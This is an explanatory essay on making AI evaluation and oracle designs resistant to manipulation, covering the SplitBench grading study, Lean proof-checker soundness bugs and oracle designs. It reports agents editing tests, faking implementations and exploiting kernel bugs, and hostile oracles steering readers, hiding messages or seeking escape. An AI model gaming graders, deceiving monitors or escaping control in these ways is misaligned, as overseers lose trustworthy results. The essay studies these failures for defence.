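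The 180 conversions came from the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. Of the 22 tasks that were not converted, 14 needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as special system privileges, and 8 failed for practical reasons, such as their size.

To check whether the converted tasks still graded normally, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them, then ran both the original grader and SplitBench on the same files. The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed the test files or added broken tests, which only the original grader took into account. The last disagreement came from a program whose result varied from run to run.

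The figure excludes seven attempts that SplitBench left ungraded because of a conversion error involving links between files. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, the agreement rate would be 98.2%. Separating the judge from the candidate therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary work, at least for tasks where the two can be separated.

The converting agent also wrote attacks against each conversion, 429 in all, and a conversion entered SplitBench only if it rejected the attacks written for it. SplitBench therefore accepted none of them by design. The original graders accepted 230, including one that deleted a vulnerable file to "fix" it. This result is more informative because it shows how easily a task-specific attack gets past the original graders.

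### Attacks on the converted tasks

In a better test, the team had Claude Opus 5.5, the same model that had converted and reviewed the tasks, try to attack them. It attempted each task twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's adapter and the judge's code as well. It never received the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts completed with the code (75%) and 117 of the 139 completed without it (84%).

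The table divides the 64 undeserved passes by cause.

| Cause of the pass | Without grading code | With grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak test in the original benchmark | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Publicly available answers | 7 | 5 |

The weak tests were inherited from the original benchmarks, whose graders also accepted 40 of these 47 passes. In one DeepSWE task, the candidate has to convert a geographic index into a storable form and back. The test runs both conversions in the same process, so the attacker's "storable form" was a pointer to the original object in memory. Another task checks a program's results only if the result files exist, so the attacker produced no files. Knowing the grading code helped a great deal here, as 20 of the 34 affected tasks were beaten only by the attacker that had it.

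The AI reviewer missed both conversion errors. In the chessboard task, a comment in the judge's code gave away the answer, which shows that the people or agents writing a judge can expose hidden data. In the other task, the conversion never checked the server that the agent was supposed to set up. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have caught both errors.

Twelve passes relied on answers that the attacker remembered from training or found online. Containers cannot make a published answer secret again, so a benchmark that needs to prevent this must keep its test inputs unpublished.

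We learn the most about the design from the three faked implementations. The adapter has to load the candidate's code to run it, so that code can act from inside the adapter's process. In one task, the agent had to add moving-window statistics to a data library, and the candidate passed the calls to another library that already had them. In the second, the agent had to make a web library reject header values that contain line breaks. The candidate left the library unrepaired and replaced the adapter's function with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection. In the third, the candidate's code stopped the tests from running and wrote the whole observation itself. The expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, could be inferred from the task description and the judge's code.

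These cases show that some answers are much easier to fake than others. If the judge checks only whether an error occurred, a candidate can often predict the right reply without doing the work. A long list of computed values is harder to supply, unless another program on the machine can compute them. The original graders rejected all three fakes, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapters. The original graders would have been easier to attack, because there the candidate's code could have reported a pass without producing any correct values.

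Houlamy and colleagues don't count the fakes as flaws in SplitBench because the design never relied on the adapter being honest. That describes the design fairly, but someone using the scores to choose a candidate would still end up with work that doesn't do the task.

The zero in the top row is also limited evidence about large searches. If the 307 completed attempts were independent and equally likely to find a flaw, finding none would rule out only rates above about 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. By the pool-size formula, a rate near 1% would still make a successful attack more likely than not in a pool of 100 candidates. The attacker was also told not to try escaping its container, gaining extra privileges or attacking the components that control network access. The team reviewed the code of those components and the container settings separately.

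The same attacker's attempts on the original graders allow a more direct comparison. Safeguards stopped most of these attempts, but 96 finished, and 71 of those passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of the 71 when it graded the same files. The other 16 passed both graders because of weak tests or public answers.

The 25% of attempts that got past SplitBench is not directly comparable to the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured for an attacker who had the source code of a repaired separate grader. The two studies used different tasks and attackers, and test code often contains the expected answers, which SplitBench's attacker never received.

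### What judging by outputs cannot see

The judge receives values but no information about how the candidate produced them. In the data-matching task, the run in which an agent downloaded the correct labels earned full marks, and so did another run, found by Zheng and colleagues, in which the agent built a proper matching program from the files it was given.

Reading the agent's logs might reveal the difference, and SplitBench records every request to the model for this purpose. But logs alone are hard to judge. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the result, the model correctly judged whether the agent had used an exploit only 36% of the time. Their system, which also records what happened on the machines, was right in 96% of the runs on which it reached a verdict. Houlamy and colleagues want people to weigh the findings of such reviews but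 don't want a verdict to depend on them directly, because an agent could word its transcript to deceive the monitor.

Some tasks don't fit the design. SplitBench can't grade speed targets, which ruled out four Terminal-Bench tasks, because the candidate controls the environment where the program runs and could falsify any time reported from it. A clock outside the candidate's process helps to some extent. Zeng and colleagues moved both the grader and the timing out of the candidate's reach on 53 KernelBench tasks. Claude Opus 5's success rate as an attacker fell from 93.1% to 3.1% when it knew only the task. When it could read the grader's code, it still succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, and in 81.1% after repeated repairs. Even if an external clock measures the elapsed time correctly, the program may not have done the required work.

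SplitBench captures only files, so, like Harbor's separate grader, it has trouble with running servers. Only three tasks in the two benchmarks were excluded for this reason, but the problem is larger elsewhere. Many tasks for agents that operate a desktop or a browser leave their result in the state of a live system, with no set of files to collect. SplitBench also can't check a property that spans several fresh environments. It therefore couldn't store the geographic index in one environment and read it back in another, which would have exposed the pointer trick.

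For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, part of the verdict still depends on reports that the candidate can forge. These tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Rewriting each test by hand would have taken a lot of work, so the judge accepts the pass or fail that the original testing software reports. The judge does compare values for the feature the agent was asked to add, so a forged report alone isn't enough to pass. But a candidate that adds the feature, breaks something else and forges the regression results can get full marks, and selection would then not favor a candidate that left everything working.

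This separation also relies on the containers. SplitBench uses Docker, whose containers share the kernel of the host's operating system, and assumes that a candidate cannot break out. One that did could reach the machine on which the judge runs.

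## Proof checkers as the strictest form of isolation

Mathematical proofs are unusual because a small program can check every step without knowing any secret answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, used this in a thought experiment called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance. An AI sealed off from the world submits a proof of it from those axioms, and a checker outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the checker and the proof, so nobody ever reads the proof.

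### One theorem, one bit

Yudkowsky presents the design in a dialogue between Alice, who proposes ever safer question-answering machines, and Bob, who points out their flaws. A machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Even a few bits on an open question, such as which of two policies is better, could let a hostile AI steer the future, since nobody can check whether the answer is honest. Bob accepts that the provability oracle might work, because the AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, however clever or hostile it is.

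The AI can still withhold a proof, so a 0 means either that it found none or that it kept one back. Suppose people ask about ten theorems, all of which the AI can prove. It can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to submit, and so influence what people try next, even though every 1 is correct. Fixing the list of questions beforehand removes most of that influence. Releasing each result at a preset time stops the AI from signalling through its speed.

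Bob's remaining objection is that the oracle is useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that some fields of mathematics might advance by decades. But researchers working on AI risk seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. If the AI were allowed to suggest them, it would again have a rich channel to its readers.

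### The objection after the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. AI systems had already produced other major results that year. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September OpenAI wrote its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, entirely in Lean. A month later, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

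A provability oracle would have output a single 1 in place of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Few mathematicians would have been surprised, because they had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. But that bit would still be useful to mathematics if it could be trusted, because hundreds of papers and books contain results that assume the hypothesis, and it would turn those results into theorems.

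Bob's complaint was about preventing a disaster, which the proof doesn't address. Yudkowsky took the news as a warning and called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Bob overstates how rarely people know which theorem they need. For example, people can state the theorem "This checker accepts only valid proofs" exactly, and would very much like to have it.

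The Riemann proof was not destroyed, so its text can still affect people who read it, and the checker does not test for that. A theorem has many valid proofs, and whoever writes one chooses among them. If each of the 17 million lines left a single free choice between two equally good options, such as two names for a variable, the text could hold about two megabytes of hidden content, and the checker would accept any of it. Nothing suggests that the Riemann proof carries a message, and the theorem is true either way.

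Those readers want more than the checker's one-bit verdict. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Destroying the proof would also have destroyed any such mathematics or connection it contained, though for now these are hard to extract anyway. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

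### Other problems with checkable answers

The same arrangement works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Computer scientists call this class NP. When the answer to an NP question is yes, there is a certificate that a program can check in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the question is whether a school can have a timetable without clashes, the certificate is such a timetable.

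A single bit can show only that a timetable exists. If the AI handed over the timetable itself, it could choose among the valid ones and encode a message in its choice. People can remove this choice by asking for the valid timetable that comes first when all of them are written as strings of zeros and ones and sorted. They extract it one bit at a time, first asking whether any valid timetable starts with 0 and, if so, whether any starts with 00. A timetable of n bits takes n questions.

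The AI can prove a yes by showing the checker a timetable. A no is harder to prove, because it means that no valid timetable starts that way, and there may be no short certificate for that. People can't just treat a missing proof as a no, because the AI could then withhold a timetable it knew about and steer the search towards one it preferred.

Interactive proofs solve this in principle by letting the checker ask random questions. In a standard example, an AI wants to show that two networks differ in structure, not just in how their nodes are labelled. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which one it picked. A powerful AI can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

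With protocols like this, a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation took. This class, PSPACE, includes the hard "no" answers about timetables. However, the checker has a small chance of error, and its random choices become a new secret, because the AI must not be able to predict them. Following the protocol may also take the AI much more computation than solving the problem, or the AI may refuse to take part. People still have to define the problem exactly.

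*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tries to relax that last requirement. Earlier results for a single AI and a checker don't hold when the computation relies on something outside itself, such as a person's judgment or the web. *How to Avoid Debate* gives efficient protocols for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the outside answers are wrong, and for outside sources with a particular algebraic structure (low-degree polynomials). The first case matters more in practice because human judgment has no such structure, but it excludes any decision that one mistaken judgment could change.

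### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works as intended, according to Computational Complexity. A user states a theorem and gives instructions called tactics, small programs that work out the steps. Lean turns the result into a complete proof with every step explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. A tactic can be buggy without doing harm, since the kernel should reject any invalid step it produces. Rocq, another proof assistant, also relies on a kernel.

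A proof checker's kernel is a much better grader than a set of tests because a proof covers every case of the statement, while tests try only some inputs. The kernel also doesn't depend on secrecy. SplitBench has to keep its expected answers secret, but knowing every rule in the kernel doesn't help anyone construct a valid proof of a false statement.

This isolation has a weakness because a Lean file is also a program. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run. Building a hostile library can therefore compromise the user's machine, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". The BenchShield agent that disabled part of a proof checker exploited this weakness.

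Submitted code can also change what a statement means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how two lines can redefine addition as multiplication and then prove "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean still displays the theorem with a plus sign.

After a DeepSeek theorem-proving model produced bogus proofs through a Lean bug that let theorems skip the kernel, Rute wrote that a model can learn to do this without any devious plan. In training, it tries millions of things, finds one that passes by accident, and learns to repeat it. Rute therefore called for an official tool that would compare each submitted proof with an independently written reference statement.

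Lean's *Comparator* takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. It builds the untrusted file inside a sandbox and exports the result as text, which it then reads outside the sandbox only as data. It checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts every step. The user can add a second check by nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

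SplitBench makes the same division, but a candidate there could pass by faking the right values. An exported proof can't be faked in this way, because any text that a correct kernel accepts is a proof, regardless of what produced it.

An older community tool, SafeVerify, also compares a solution with a reference. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, used it to measure how much the extra checks matter. SafeVerify accepted 203 of the 234 Claude Opus 4.5 proofs that had compiled in Lean, a failure rate of 13%. It accepted 90 of 92 from an OpenAI coding model. Most of the failures came from native computation rather than attacks. In native computation, Lean's compiler does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Some proofs used it for calculations as simple as the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally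 added its own axioms even after Patel had told it not to.

A strict tool is right to reject proofs that rely on native computation. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, described a text-handling function that gave one result according to Lean's logic and another when compiled. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had no fault, and Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof included an extra one for the compiled calculation. Anyone who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

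### When the kernel is wrong

Faults in a kernel are more serious. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that can never be true, it will also accept a proof of any other statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a false proof that places a malformed number in Lean's memory. SafeVerify accepted the proof because it loaded Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator rejected it because writing the number out as text and reading it back turned it into an ordinary number. SafeVerify's developer had a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving had expected attacks of this general kind when he developed Comparator, and designed Comparator to treat both the source and the compiled files as malicious.

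Later that year, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Patrick Hulin later found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting the bug required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was again unaffected.

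Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain nested definitions. Exporting the proof as text preserved the invalid part, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* states that the bug worked even against Comparator. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

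The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists the next release's fixes for five bugs that could let false proofs through, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five bugs affected people who used Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. Exporting the proof as data therefore blocks a good share of attacks, those that depend on hostile code or corrupted memory, but it cannot help when the kernel wrongly accepts well-formed data.

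*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one false proof in a million. This estimate is fair for false proofs that arise by accident, but much too optimistic for those produced by a search that tries to satisfy both checkers at once.

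The Collatz proof shows why. In the official postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura explains that nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped. But nanoda had an unrelated bug: it failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. Since Lean's kernel skipped that part, the proof could contain anything there, including the expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. An attacker can therefore find the two bugs separately and put the expression that exploits the second inside the part skipped because of the first, so the work of attacking two checkers adds up instead of multiplying.

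A second checker still helped, because the attack needed a bug in each checker at the same time. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been out for about a week, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have caught Lean's bug, because its code for these definitions was ported from Lean's and has the same bug.

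*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded to a spike in bugs found by strong AI models. They encouraged more independent checkers and simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. A public comparison site now has 36 checkers. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Its correctness theorem is the kind that Bob thought safety researchers could almost never name in advance.

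Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being asked to. That is mildly reassuring about agents at work, but less so about training and large searches, where a model can exploit a bug without intending to. DeepSeek's model did so because it was rewarded for any proof that passed.

The checks on the Riemann proof show the present standard at its best. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled, that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that the checkers nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean accept it. The Lean version used had the July and August repairs but still had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits exploited. A proof that used this fault would have had an extra axiom in its list.

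Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same family of models that helped find the proof, so the checks alone would not be very independent. But the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file. Several third parties also contributed checkers in different programming languages. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result within a day.

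### True proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect checker can still certify a theorem that doesn't say what was intended. A proof that exploits a kernel bug counts as tampering if it takes over the checker, and otherwise as exploiting a grader that misjudges its input. A repaired checker rejects the proof in either case, but it still accepts a valid proof of a badly stated theorem, because the fault there is in the test.

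Comparator catches a submission that changes the statement, as in Rute's "1 + 0 = 0", but not a mistake in the trusted file, because it compares submissions against that file.

Comparator's documentation gives an example using the Riemann hypothesis. A challenge asks the solver to fill in a blank and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever is in the blank. The challenge's author wants "true" or "false", but the solver writes "the Riemann hypothesis" and proves in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This meets every formal condition, so Comparator's developers say that another checker, possibly a person, must always look at what the solver put in such blanks.

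Specifications for programs can leave similar gaps. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss imagined a homework task to write a program that takes any number and returns a larger prime. A student could submit a program that runs forever, along with a valid proof that it has the required type, because the specification restricts what the program can return but doesn't require it to finish.

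The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had settled the statement before the proof existed, so whoever wrote the proof could not pick an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts in Lean and number theory vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. The checkers verified the 17 million lines, so people had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it.

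Few practical tasks have a statement that short or that well studied. Ten AI agents built and proved an implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, and kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break it. The attempt exposed two bugs, both outside what the agents had proved. One was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume to be correct. The other allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification did not rule out.

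## Answers limited to a short list

Few questions have answers that a program can check as strictly as a proof. No program can confirm that one research project is more promising than another, or that a company should hire the second applicant instead of the fifth. For such questions, people can still limit what an untrusted AI can tell them by writing out the permitted answers in advance and having the AI pick one.

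The idea comes from work on oracles. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined several ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable problems even with this narrow kind of AI. They argued that isolation guarantees little if the AI's aims conflict with those of its users, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites them on that point. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs meant to be safe even with a hostile and extremely capable AI. One hides some of the answers from everybody, and the other, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose its answer from a short, fixed list.

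### The list and the reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately pessimistic model. People ask the oracle a question, it picks an output, and it gets a reward. At least one possible output, which they call e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can output anything will therefore always choose e.

Their solution is to exclude e by making the oracle choose from a list L of allowed answers, in the simplest case "yes" and "no". For questions that need more general answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing only messages shorter than K. The design doesn't rely on the oracle having safe goals, because even if its main goal is to escape, no answer on the list lets it do so.

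In their main example, L is the list of companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. People read the answer and act on it. At the end of the week they pay the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company it chose, |L| is the number of companies, and r(o) is the company's rank by actual performance, counting the best as 1. With five companies, the rewards are as follows.

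| Rank of the chosen company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

This reward doesn't quite match the question. Suppose company A has an even chance of finishing first or last, while company B is certain to finish second. Choosing A earns 0.5 on average and choosing B earns 0.75, so the oracle names B, which has no chance of being the best. A reward of 1 for first place and 0 for any other place would lead the oracle to name the company most likely to win.

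The AI's choice from the list can also move the price it is predicting. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that an answer affects what it describes when people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

### When the reward ends

The argument that a low-bandwidth oracle is safe has three premises:

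1. The oracle can affect the outside world only through its answer.
2. No answer on the list is dangerous.
3. The oracle's reward depends only on the current question.

If all three premises are true, the oracle's best strategy is to give the listed answer with the highest expected reward. Each premise takes some work to establish, and the one about rewards is the easiest to misjudge.

An oracle that collects rewards over many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to work in separate episodes, in which it answers, receives its reward, and gains nothing from what happens later.

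*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes the cleanest version of this idea, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, explains that BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has no more reward to earn. It therefore gains no reward from having power outside the room. This result holds only in the limit of long learning, and the algorithm can't be run in practice.

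The stock-picking oracle can't use the sealed room, because its reward depends on what the market does after people have read its answer. Its episode includes a week in which influence over the world could increase its reward. During that week, the only protection is that no answer on the list would help it gain influence.

*MONA* (2025) describes a related but more practical training method. It rewards a model for each step alone and ignores the value of what follows. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, the reward includes an overseer's judgment of how good the step looks for the long run, made without waiting for real results. A stock picker trained this way would be rewarded at once by someone who judged whether the choice was sensible. That removes the week in which the pick could influence its own reward, but it rewards choices for looking sensible rather than for turning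 out well.

The length of an episode can matter a great deal. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that only gives advice and earns approval in each round. A number ε stands for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If a person starts by following the advice 10% of the time, each message has η = 0.1, and reliance doesn't fade, the person follows the advice 69% of the time after ten rounds. Building reliance benefits the AI only later, so it is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the AI's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

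A designer who promises episodic rewards needs to specify how long an episode lasts and what carries over into the next. Short lists have an advantage here because Oberman's main result about people losing power assumes an AI that can recommend anything the person could have done, and an AI with five permitted answers usually can't.

### One bit between two policies

An oracle's answer can do harm even while the oracle stays in its box, as Bob objected in the provability-oracle dialogue when Alice wanted to ask which of two policies is better. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of danger leaves out this harm because they define danger as escape, and it is hard to see how a bare "yes" could release anything.

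Suppose policy A leaves a 10% chance of disaster and policy B leaves 30%, and people can't tell which is safer. If they toss a coin, the risk is 20% on average. An honest oracle lowers it to 10%, while a hostile one raises it to 30% without needing any clever wording.

An oracle limited to a short list can do no worse than choose the worst entry. Whoever writes the list should therefore check that every entry would be acceptable even if an enemy were choosing. A list of five ordinary stocks to hold for a week would pass this test, but a list of two policies for dealing with dangerous AI might not.

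The test gets harder as the list gets longer. If one research project in 1,000 would do serious harm, a random choice from a list of a million does serious harm 0.1% of the time, but a hostile oracle can pick the worst of about 1,000 harmful projects.

One reply to Bob is that an oracle with episodic rewards has no reason to care about the future, so it would name the better policy to earn the reward. This reply is fair when the episode is short and people can judge the result by the end of it, but neither condition holds for policies meant to prevent a disaster decades away.

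Long episodes also restore an oracle's motive to give bad advice. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle in the post *Contest*. In one of the post's examples, the reward arrives after a year. A commenter described a case in which a hostile AI is about to appear and one of the listed options would stop it. An oracle that cares only about its own reward should advise against that option, because the hostile AI could take over and give it the maximum reward. The situation is unusual, but the oracle needs no long-term goals of its own to behave this way.

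### Who writes the list

If an AI writes the entries on the list, counting only the bits in the answer leaves out most of the information that gets through. For example, choosing between two AI-written plans of 1,000 words each takes one bit, but the people who carry out the chosen plan read all 1,000 words.

Most selection limits the answer to a short list. When a coding tool writes twenty programs and a grader picks one, the choice carries about 4.3 bits, since 2^4.3 is about 20, while the program may be thousands of characters long. The list restricts only the system that chooses, so it gives almost no protection if the same model also wrote the entries.

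People can avoid this by generating the list from a simple rule, such as every company on the exchange or every date next year, so that no entry contains text an AI composed. Otherwise somebody has to check the entries. At one minute each, checking 1,024 entries takes 17 hours, and checking a million takes about nine years of eight-hour working days.

### Estimating the shortest dangerous message

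Armstrong and O'Rourke don't explain how to estimate K. In their example, they assume people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. Five bits can encode one character from a 32-character alphabet, and 100 bits can encode 20 characters, or about three words.

The available evidence shows only that some messages are too long to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played an oracle and tried to persuade another, playing its supervisor, to let it out. The oracle's player succeeded surprisingly often, but could argue at length, so these experiments don't show whether a limit of 5 or 50 bits would be safe.

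Testing messages on people wouldn't help much either. There are 1,048,576 possible messages of exactly 20 bits. If one of them is dangerous and researchers show volunteers 1,000 messages chosen at random, there is about a 0.1% chance that the dangerous one is included, but an oracle that could identify it would send it straight away. The volunteers might also react differently from the people who later use the oracle.

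I think the idea of a single K is mistaken anyway,

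## Answers and plans that act through the people who use them

An oracle's answers can affect their own scores even if its box never leaks and nobody can alter its grader. For example, if a stock-picking oracle's reward depends on the share price of the company it names, investors can push up that price by buying shares in response to its answer. The price increase is real, and the grader is working correctly when it rewards the oracle for it.

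### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling answer becomes true, or closer to true, because people hear it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that is rewarded for accurate share-price forecasts. The system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the system enough, the forecast can bankrupt the company, and the system then receives full reward.

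A forecast can also turn out false because people act on it. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want this to happen. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail and engineers then repair it, the warning was valuable even though the forecast was wrong. A reward for accuracy would favour warnings that nobody can act on.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formal condition for questions that are safe from this problem. Add a blank answer ∅ to the list L, meaning that the oracle stays silent. A reward R is top answer preserving if

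argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where both sides search over the answers o′ in L. The left side is the answer that would score best in a world where the oracle had stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people hear it.

The condition allows an answer to affect the world, as long as the best answer stays the same. Suppose company A's shares would rise 10% in a week without any forecast, every other company's would rise 4%, and whichever company the oracle names gains 3 more points. A would rise 13% if named, while any other company would rise only 7% if named, still less than A's 10%. The best answer is A either way, so this question meets the condition.

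The bank-run forecast mentioned earlier fails the condition. Suppose the oracle receives a reward of 1 for correctly answering "yes" or "no" on whether depositors will start a run this month. If it gives no answer or answers "no", the chance of a run is 2%, so answering "no" has an average reward of 0.98. But if depositors trust the oracle and it answers "yes", they rush to withdraw their money and a run becomes 99% likely. Answering "yes" therefore has an average reward of 0.99, so an oracle that maximises its reward answers "yes" and causes the run.

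As oracles become more accurate and people trust them more, fewer questions meet the condition that makes them safe to ask in this way. Depositors might ignore a "yes" from an unknown system but not from one that has been right a hundred times. In the stock example, the condition fails once the oracle's choice adds more than 6 points to a share price, because naming B then puts B first.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

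The counterfactual oracle is Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, and it removes the need to find such questions. It works as follows.

1. People ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle writes down an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. This happens rarely, say once in 100 questions.
3. If the draw spares the answer, people shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read what it wrote.
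4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle according to its accuracy.

Let E stand for an erasure, and let I be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is then

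P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E].

Write m for E(F|E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F|E) + (m − o)².

Since nobody reads o after an erasure, neither the variance nor m depends on o. The oracle can reduce only the last term, which is zero when o = m. Its best answer is therefore E(F|E). The probability P(E) multiplies the whole expression without changing the best answer, so erasures can be rare.

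If people scored published answers instead, F would depend on o, and the oracle could reduce both parts of the error. The forecast of bankruptcy does this very well, because the price of a worthless share is easy to predict. Under the counterfactual design, the oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers, even by persuading them to release it, because its reward is already fixed at 0 by the time they see the answer.

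Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, this one can give answers of any length. People can ask several questions at once and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Longer answers weaken the guarantee, though, because a paragraph or a proof has many equally good versions, while a number has only one best value. The reward gives the oracle no reason either to choose a harmful version or to avoid one.

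### The experiment with 26 companies

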